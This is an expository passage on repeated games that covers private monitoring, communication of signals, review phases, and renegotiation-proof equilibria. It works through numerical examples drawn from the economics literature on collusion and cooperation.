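So far, somebody could always detect a deviation with certainty, either by seeing the action or by receiving a payoff that only a deviation could explain. Often, though, each player receives only a random private signal whose probabilities depend on what everyone did. For example, a firm whose sales fall can't be sure whether a rival secretly cut its price or demand was weak that month, and its rivals don't see its sales figures. Secret price cutting is the leading example in Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998).

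Noise can disrupt every stage of a punishment. A bad signal can start one even if everyone complies, like the false alarms in tests for randomising. Players may also fail to start it together. If only player 2 gets a bad signal about player 1 and harms her, player 1 still gets 2 instead of 0, and player 3 may think player 2 is the cheater. Sugaya (2012) traces this difficulty to the players' lack of shared information about the past in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*.

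Players can share what they saw, but a disagreement between two witnesses no longer proves that one of them is lying. Two honest witnesses who are each independently right 90 per cent of the time will disagree 18 per cent of the time. A punisher can also skip her part in the punishment and blame any bad report on chance.

### Reports that affect only other players

Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players willingly announce what they observed. Compte (1998) does the same in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*. In *Folk Theorem with Communication*, Obara (2005) explains the device that both use. A player's report may shift future payoffs between two other players, but it never changes her own, so she gains nothing by lying.

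A version of the three-player game shows how this can reward a punisher. Players 2 and 3 are supposed to harm player 1 for one period, and everyone sees all actions except player 2's. Player 3 gets a signal about player 2's action. The signal is good with probability 0.9 if player 2 did her part and 0.5 if she idled. Player 3 then announces the signal, and the announcement determines who helps in later periods.

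| Player 3's report | Who helps | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Player 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bad | Player 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Player 3 gets 5 whether the report is good or bad. If a bad report instead made players 1 and 2 both help, payoffs would be (4, 4, 6), and player 3 would report a bad signal every time. Player 1 knows whether player 2 harmed her, but the others have to ignore what she says because she gains 2 a period from a bad report.

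Player 2 expects 4.8 per period after harming player 1 and 4 after idling. Harming lowers her current payoff by 6, so she complies if 0.8δ/(1−δ) is at least 6, which means δ must be at least 0.882. If the signal were never wrong, a δ of 0.75 would be enough, as in the earlier case where only the bonus motivated the punishers.

An honest punisher now loses her bonus one time in ten, but the group as a whole loses nothing, because payoffs add up to 13 after either report.

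The method needs at least three players, because someone other than the two whose payoffs change must make the report. The remaining players must also be able to tell which of the two deviated. Suppose players 1 and 2 should both help, and player 3 sees only a noisy signal of their combined effort. If a bad report moved payoff from player 1 to player 2, player 2 could gain by idling. Kandori and Matsushima therefore assume that the other players' signals can statistically distinguish one player's deviations from another's. According to Obara, this holds for typical signal distributions only if the number of possible combinations of the other players' signals is at least the two players' total number of actions minus one. Each player in the three-player game has four actions, so player 3 needs at least seven different signals.

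### Releasing reports at intervals

If the players can't move payoff from a suspect to someone else, they have to destroy it. Suppose a player could gain g = 1 by idling when she should help. The signal about her is bad with probability π = 0.1 if she helps and π′ = 0.5 if she idles. To deter her, the penalty for a bad signal must be at least g/(π′−π) = 2.5 in total payoff. If she always helps, she still pays it one time in ten, so her expected loss is

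gπ/(π′−π) = 0.25

in every period. More patience doesn't reduce this loss.

Compte shows that players can reduce it by delaying their reports. They store their signals for a block of T periods and announce them all at the end. In Obara's version of the method, which goes back to work by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce on public signals, the players punish only if all T signals were bad. Idling once raises the probability of punishment by π^(T−1)(π′−π), so the penalty has to be

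g / [π^(T−1)(π′−π)]

An honest player incurs the penalty with probability π^T. Her expected loss is again gπ/(π′−π), but she now has this loss once per block instead of once per period. The table leaves out discounting within the block.

| Block length T | Chance of punishing an honest player | Penalty needed | Expected loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1% | 25 | 0.125 |
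| 3 | 0.1% | 250 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 25,000 | 0.05 |

Longer blocks make mistakes rarer and reduce the payoff lost to providing incentives, but they require very large penalties. Losing 1 per period forever adds up to 250 only if the discount factor δ is about 0.996, and to 25,000 only if δ is about 0.99996.

The players must keep their signals to themselves until the block ends. If a player learned after one period that the signal about her had been good, she would know that no punishment could follow, and she would idle for the rest of the block.

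### When a player can guess how she is doing

Compte assumes that a player who complies learns nothing about the others' signals from her own. Without this assumption, she may work out partway through a block that she is safe from punishment.

Suppose blocks last ten periods and a player's own signal is high or low with equal probability. The signal about her is bad with probability 0.05 when her own is high and 0.15 when it is low, so the average is still 0.1. After nine high signals in a row, the chance that all nine signals about her were bad is 0.05⁹ instead of 0.1⁹, which makes the threat she faces in the tenth period 512 times weaker. A penalty large enough to deter her even then would also make the expected loss 512 times larger. Obara points out that even a slight correlation causes this problem, because the loss disappears only if blocks become very long.

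Obara's solution is to let a player's own reports count in her test. Suppose two players each get a high or low signal. If player 1 complied, the signals match with probability 0.9, whichever signal she got. If she deviated, they match with probability 0.7. She gets a bad mark in each period when the announced signals differ, and a punishment follows only if she gets one in every period of the block.

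A player who complies and reports truthfully has a 0.1 chance of a bad mark whichever signal she sees, so she can't learn from her signals how the test is going. Deviating raises the chance to at least 0.3. Lying after complying raises it to 0.9, because her report then usually contradicts the other player's.

In general, the marks are random, with probabilities that depend on everyone's reports. The players choose these probabilities so that an honest player who complies always faces the same chance of a bad mark, and any lie or deviation raises it. This is possible if complying makes her signals predict the others' signals in a way she cannot imitate by lying or after deviating. Only one player needs to meet this condition. The players can motivate everyone else by transferring payoff between her and the others, so only her test destroys payoff. The method also works with two players.

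### A strict reason to tell the truth

A player whose reports don't affect her own payoff is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. In the example with player 3's report, a slight grudge against player 2 would make player 3 lie. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly strict equilibrium for repeated games with private monitoring and communication*, therefore require strict incentives. After every public history, a player must lose at least a fixed amount η in total payoff if she chooses an action other than the prescribed one or sends a false report that would affect later play.

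Kandori and Matsushima had also discussed strict incentives, using a scoring rule that rewards accurate reports. McLean and colleagues note that this incentive vanishes in the limit when players are minmaxing someone. In their own construction, η stays fixed as δ approaches 1.

While the others minmax player i, each punisher's later payoff depends on what everyone except i reports. A punisher who shirks or lies lowers her later payoff by at least η on average. Only player i's payoff has to be low, so the punishers' later payoffs can vary as much as their incentives require. Player i's later payoff doesn't depend on the reports, so she would have no strict reason to be truthful, and the others ignore her reports.

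The target must also strictly prefer her best reply. In the three-player game she gets 0 by idling and −1 by helping, so any η up to 1 is possible. If two replies were equally good for her, the others could not hold her exactly to her minmax level.

Strict incentives rule out randomising, because players randomise only when they are indifferent between actions. Rewards then don't have to match δ exactly, but players can't use harsher punishments such as the unpredictable raids in the warehouse game.

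McLean and colleagues also show that incentives can't be much stricter than this. A stricter requirement would be that any deviation lower a player's payoff by the equivalent of a fixed amount in every later period, instead of by a fixed total. No equilibrium meets this requirement if players are patient enough.

### Whether players need to talk

*Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) gives an example in which cooperation is impossible unless the players talk. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each player then sees one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever the players did. If both cooperated, their signals match with probability 1 − 2ε, where ε is small. Otherwise, their signals match half the time.

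If the players don't share their signals, neither learns anything about what the other did, because each signal is a coin toss whatever the other player does. Neither player can respond to a defection, so both always defect and get 0.

If they announce their signals, they can cooperate for as long as the announcements match and defect forever after the first mismatch. Defecting raises the chance of a mismatch from 2ε to 1/2, whatever the defector announces. A player who has cooperated wants to be truthful, because a lie would almost certainly cause a mismatch. Each player's average payoff is

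2(1−δ)/(1 − δ + 2δε)

With δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 this is 1.69, while a player who defects once can expect only 1.06.

Communication helps here because cooperation makes the players' signals more alike. In a second example, the signals are closely related only when both players defect. A player can then defect and announce a signal at random, and the announcements will look the same as if she had cooperated. In this example, cooperation is impossible with or without communication.

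Awaya and Krishna also prove a general upper limit on what players can get without talking. It depends on δ and on how far one player's actions can shift the probabilities of the others' signals. In an example with three signals, δ = 0.8 and very small shifts, players can average at most 0.768 each without talking, but they can get 1.887 by talking. When they talk, announcements one step apart lead to punishment only about a quarter of the time, while announcements at opposite ends always do.

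The limit rises as players become more patient. For the same signals at δ = 0.99 it would be about 23.5, which rules out nothing because no player can get more than 3. The result therefore doesn't conflict with *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011), which proves a folk theorem for patient players who cannot talk. That theorem holds for all but exceptional signal distributions if the payoff set has full dimension and each player has at least twice as many possible signals as there are actions across all players. In a two-player game with two actions each, that is eight signals per player. The example with coin-toss signals is one of the exceptions.

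Sugaya divides the game into long review phases, because many weak signals add up to a strong one. Suppose a daily signal is good with probability 0.6 if a player cooperates and 0.3 if she defects. Over a year, she would average 219 good signals if she always cooperates and 110 if she always defects, and chance typically shifts either count by only about 9. Within a phase, the players exchange messages through their actions.

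Sugaya's punishers are willing to punish without a bonus. The players form a ring in which each controls the next one's payoff. At the start of each phase, player 1 chooses either a generous or a harsh strategy towards player 2. Player 3, who controls player 1's payoff, makes up any difference between what the two strategies earn player 1, much as the correction term did for a punisher who randomised. Player 1 is therefore always willing to be harsh when player 2's record requires it.

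### Punishments that require no sacrifice

In many of these results, players punish by switching to an equilibrium of the stage game, which they are all willing to play. The table shows how low a player's payoff can be in each folk theorem.

| Result | Do players talk? | Payoffs it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Compte, three or more players | Yes | Above a one-shot equilibrium |
| Kandori and Matsushima | Yes | Above the minmax level |
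| Obara | Yes | Above a one-shot equilibrium |
| Sugaya (2012) | Yes | Above a one-shot equilibrium |
| McLean and colleagues | Yes | Above the minmax level without randomising |
| Sugaya (2011) | No | Above the minmax level |

Compte shows that two players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome. In the three-player game, results that cover only payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium don't cover (3, 5, 5).

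Sugaya's 2012 paper stops there because doing so makes lies easier to deter. If two players' messages are very unlikely to occur together, nobody can tell which of them lied. Playing a one-shot equilibrium for a long time punishes both of them, and neither needs an extra incentive to take part.

Capitaine and colleagues make the same choice. Their players start a permanent punishment when a statistical test suggests cheating, a strategy they compare to financial auditing and to anti-doping programmes that track an athlete's blood values over time. All players see the same actions, so everyone knows when the test suggests cheating. Players must be more patient when detection is slower. Suppose cheating raises a player's payoff by 1 a period until it is detected, and the punishment then lowers it by 1 a period. Apart from an allowance for false alarms, δ raised to the power of the expected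 detection time must be at least 1/2. That requires δ to be at least 0.966 if detection takes 20 periods and 0.993 if it takes 100. Capitaine and colleagues note that minmaxing would allow a stronger result, but that the punishers would then need incentives to carry it out.

Noise makes those incentives harder to provide. Obara outlines an extension in which the players minmax one another at the same time, but a reward for one player may come out of another's payoff. In the example with player 3's report, player 1 gains 2 a period if player 2 appears to have shirked. If player 1 could influence player 3's signal, she might make player 2 appear to have shirked and so earn more during her punishment than the others meant to allow. To prevent this, Obara tests every player separately and rewards those who pass, without taking the reward from anyone else.

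## Whether players who can talk would call the punishment off

Players who can tell one another about a deviation can also discuss what to do about it. In the three-player game, all three would prefer to skip the punishment. Payoffs are (0, −2, −2) while players 2 and 3 punish player 1, and would be (3, 5, 5) if they went straight to the reward phase. The bonus makes each punisher willing to do her part if the other does hers, but it gives nobody a reason to reject a proposal that they all stop.

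If player 1 expects a proposal to call off the punishment to succeed, nothing deters her from cheating. She gets 4 by idling, goes back to 3, and can idle again whenever she likes. Each time she does, players 2 and 3 get 4 instead of 5, so their ability to negotiate after a breach leaves them worse off.

### Equilibria that nobody would want to leave

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if none of its continuations is strictly better for every player than another. A continuation is the play that the strategies prescribe after some history. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same condition. The players compare only continuations of the same equilibrium because they already accept those as credible. If they believe they can cooperate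 after one history, it is hard to see why they would think it impossible after another.

The bonus strategies fail this test. With one period of harm and δ = 0.9, average payoffs at the start of player 1's punishment are (2.7, 4.3, 4.3), all lower than in the reward phase. The threat to idle forever, which can sustain (5, 5, 5), also fails because everyone would rather go back to helping.

For two-player games, Farrell and Maskin give a condition that involves only the stage game. Suppose the agreed payoffs are v₁ and v₂, both above the minmax level. To punish player 1, there must be a pair of actions such that

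- player 1 gets less than v₁ even if she replies as well as she can, and
- player 2 gets at least v₂.

Punishing player 2 requires a corresponding pair. If both pairs exist, sufficiently patient players can sustain v₁ and v₂. The condition is also necessary, except that the player being punished may get exactly her agreed payoff. According to *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025), the original proof of sufficiency has a gap. A repair published in 2019 requires at least one of the two punishers to get strictly more than her agreed payoff.

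A delayed bonus cannot meet this condition, because the punisher has to do well during the punishment itself. In the continuation that is worst for player 1, player 2 must average at least v₂, or both players would prefer to restart the game. If player 2's payoff were low in the first period and higher later, she would want to skip the first period. Player 1 would not object, because no continuation is worse for player 1 than this one.

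### Paying the punisher at once

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a punisher can do well immediately. Farrell and Maskin use these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose player 1 defects when both players should cooperate. In the next period she has to cooperate while player 2 defects, and after that both cooperate again. Player 1 gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 a period later, so a δ of at least 1/3 deters her. If she refuses to cooperate during her punishment, she also gains 1, but the punishment starts again and she loses 3 a period later. Player 2 gets 3 while punishing, instead of the 2 she gets when both cooperate, so she would reject any proposal to forgive player 1.

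*Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (van Damme, 1986) showed that patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector above the minmax levels in this way, with a punisher who always profits from punishing. A review of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), contrasts this with the usual proof of the folk theorem, in which a punisher complies only because the original cheater would otherwise punish her. Sustaining mutual cooperation this way requires no more patience than the threat to defect forever, since both work only if δ is at least 1/3.

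Farrell and Maskin point out that this is unusual. In other games, the possibility of renegotiation rules out some divisions of the gains from cooperation. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the market price is 2 minus their total output. Their joint profit is then at most 1. If firm 1 overproduces, its punishment is to stop producing while firm 2 serves the market alone. Firm 2 has to produce enough to deter firm 1 from returning, but beyond a certain point more output lowers firm 2's own profit. If firm 2's agreed profit is 8/9, it can produce at most 4/3 without earning less than that. Firm 1 could then make 1/9 by returning to the market, so the punishment works only if firm 1's agreed profit is above 1/9.

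The table shows the lowest payoff one of two patient players can get in an efficient outcome, where neither could get more without the other getting less.

| Game | Least for one player | The other player then gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | just over 0 | just under 2.67 |
| Firms that choose quantities | just over 1/9 | just under 8/9 |
| Firms that choose prices | about 0.318 | about 0.682 |

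Firms that choose prices are harder to punish because a punisher can profit only by charging a price that the other firm could undercut. The punisher has to vary its price at random, and even then it can't hold the other firm's profit very low. If renegotiation were impossible, either firm's profit could be anything above 0 in both of these games.

Renegotiation can also rule out cooperation altogether. Farrell and Maskin give a version of stone-scissors-paper in which a player gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing or tying. Whatever a punisher does, her opponent's best reply gets him at least as much as she gets. Only the one-shot equilibrium payoffs, 1/3 each, survive renegotiation. But Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that survives renegotiation if players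 are patient enough.

Kivinen and Kuzmics apply the condition to an expert who repeatedly advises a decision-maker. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the expert can be completely truthful even though the decision-maker uses her information entirely to his own advantage, because he threatens to ignore her forever if she lies. But both would want to call off this punishment, since it wastes her knowledge. A punishment that met the condition would have to give him at least his usual payoff, which is already the highest possible. He could get that only by continuing to believe her, and then she could gain by lying. So if their interests conflict at all, his payoff must stay some distance below the maximum, however patient they are. In efficient equilibria that meet the condition, the expert can be truthful, but the decision-maker has to compromise between her preferred action and his own.

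Players might still abandon an equilibrium that passes the weak test, because they might all prefer a different one that also passes. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *strongly renegotiation-proof* if there is no history after which such an alternative is better for everyone. For patient firms that choose quantities, the stronger requirement raises each firm's minimum share of the joint profit from 1/9 to 1/4. No equilibrium meets it when patient firms choose prices.

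### Why this fails in the three-player game

Whether the players can reward punishers immediately depends on the payoffs they want to sustain. They can for (5, 5, 5), where everyone helps. If a player fails to help, she has to help alone for one period while the others idle. She gets 3 in that period, and the others get 5, as usual. This deters her if δ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for the threat to idle forever. The other two neither gain nor lose by punishing her, so they have no reason to call the punishment off.

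For (3, 5, 5) this is impossible, because player 1 is already the only one who helps. Any punishment has to hold her below 3, and she can get 4 by idling if nobody harms her. Each act of harm lowers her payoff by 2, so the punishers must harm her more than once every two periods on average. This lowers their combined payoff by more than 3 from the 10 they get in the reward phase. They can't make up the loss by helping each other, because helping lowers the helper's payoff by as much as it raises the other punisher's. It also raises player 1's payoff, so they would have to harm her even more.

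The punishers therefore get less than 7 between them, so at least one of them gets less than 5. With two players, this would be enough for them to call the punishment off. With three, the punishment fails the weak test only if *everyone* would gain from stopping, and the players can prevent that by sparing one punisher the loss.

Suppose player 3 alone harms player 1, who has to help during her punishment, while player 2 idles. Payoffs are (1, 5, −1) for one period and (3, 5, 5) afterwards. Anyone who deviates becomes the next target and is punished the same way. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.70. Player 2 gets 5 whether or not the punishment goes ahead, and no continuation gives her more, so no alternative continuation is one that all three would prefer.

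This protection is slight. Players 1 and 3 would both gain if player 3 held back, and player 2 would lose nothing. If player 3 offered to help for one period instead of harming, payoffs in that period would be (4, 6, 4), and all three would gain. The weak test excludes this offer only because the equilibrium never prescribes those actions. Farrell and Maskin doubted that their concepts suit games with more than two players, because smaller groups could make their own deals.

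Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study a large community whose members meet in pairs and can exert effort for each other. If everyone sees what happens in every meeting, renegotiation does not reduce cooperation. A player who shirks must work for her next partner and get nothing in return, while all other pairs keep cooperating. Earlier studies found that renegotiation limits cooperation, partly because they assumed that both partners behave alike during a punishment. If only the two partners see what happens in a meeting, they can renegotiate in secret. This reduces cooperation, but the share of the gains lost approaches zero as the community grows.

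### Whether to trust an offer to forgive

Farrell and Maskin assume that once the players agree to forgive, the original strategies no longer apply. They also describe Peter DeMarzo's approach, which treats those strategies as a social norm that any player can return to at any time. An agreement to depart from the norm then works only if everyone involved benefits from it now and at every later point. DeMarzo found that patient players in two-player games can still sustain every efficient payoff vector above the minmax levels, and that in some of these games they can sustain the inefficient ones as well.

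The three-player game illustrates why a player might distrust forgiveness. Suppose that, under the norm, player 2 becomes the next target if both punishers hold back. Player 1 cheats, and all three agree to skip her punishment. One period later, player 1 can invoke the norm and demand that player 2 be punished for her leniency. At δ = 0.9, player 1 then expects an average of 4.3 instead of 3, because she is now a punisher and due a bonus. Player 2 expects only 2.93 from forgiving player 1, but 4.3 from punishing her. If player 2 foresees this, she will insist on punishing player 1.

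Geir Asheim, whose work Farrell and Maskin also describe, showed that distrust can arise during the forgiveness itself. A player who has agreed to return to cooperation may cheat in that same period and then invoke the norm, which prescribes no punishment for her because nobody was following it when she cheated. The other player may lose more from the cheating than from the punishment they both agreed to skip.

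A norm can also penalise a player for making the proposal. Safronov and Strulovici (2018), in *Contestable Norms*, imagine two coworkers, Ann and Bob, who get 0.5 each and could get 1 each by cooperating. Ann could propose this, but their norm gives Bob 2 and Ann 0 if he rejects a proposal. Bob would therefore reject it, so Ann says nothing and they each continue to get 0.5.

This works only if some outcome favours the person who rejects the proposal at the proposer's expense. If the only efficient outcome gave them 1 each, Bob could not gain by refusing, and inefficient play would not survive. Safronov and Strulovici find that when two players can make proposals very often, a player's lowest possible payoff is roughly what she would get at the outcome best for the other player. Letting the players pay each other can therefore make bad outcomes more durable, because money can be used to reward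 the person who refuses.

### Modelling the negotiation

All these approaches depend on what happens if someone refuses to renegotiate. *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining* (Miller and Watson, 2013) makes this explicit by having two players negotiate, and possibly pay each other, at the start of every period. *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2023) explains the theory with a simple employment relationship. It shows that assuming players keep any credible agreement they make isn't enough, because the strategies could still reward a player for rejecting a good offer, as in Ann and Bob's case.

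They therefore assume that what happens after talks fail cannot depend on who made the offer, what it was, or whether anyone tried to pay. It can still depend on how players behaved in earlier periods. They also assume that players carry out an agreement if it leads to play that their equilibrium already contains, or to the best equilibrium that satisfies the same rules.

Under these assumptions, the players always agree on play with the same total payoff, even after someone has cheated. A breach changes only how they divide that total. If talks fail, play can be wasteful, which Miller and Watson compare to strikes and lockouts in an earlier draft, *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*. The threat of waste affects the bargain, but in equilibrium the players never carry it out. By the same logic, player 1 would pay for a breach in the three-player game with payments,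 as with the fines described earlier.

The total can still be lower than in the best subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the employment example, an effort of e costs the worker e² and is worth e + e² to the employer, so it creates a joint gain of e. If the players could commit not to renegotiate, they could sustain an effort of up to δ/(1−δ), or 9 at δ = 0.9. With renegotiation, this limit is multiplied by the worker's bargaining power, which is between 0 and 1, so it is 4.5 if she and the employer have equal power. The limit is lower because a worker who has done her job gets only her bargaining share of the joint gain, so that is all she can lose by shirking.

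*Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov 2025) describes another model, which Safronov developed with Strulovici, for two-player games in which only a wasteful punishment can deter cheating. Whenever the players get a chance to renegotiate, they return to efficient cooperation, and they renegotiate as often as they can without making cheating worthwhile. If two firms share a monopoly profit under the threat of a price war, each firm needs a larger share to keep cooperating when the war would be shorter. The war can be shortened only until these minimum shares add up to the whole profit. At that point only one division of the profit is possible, and each firm's payoff is proportional to what it could gain by cheating.
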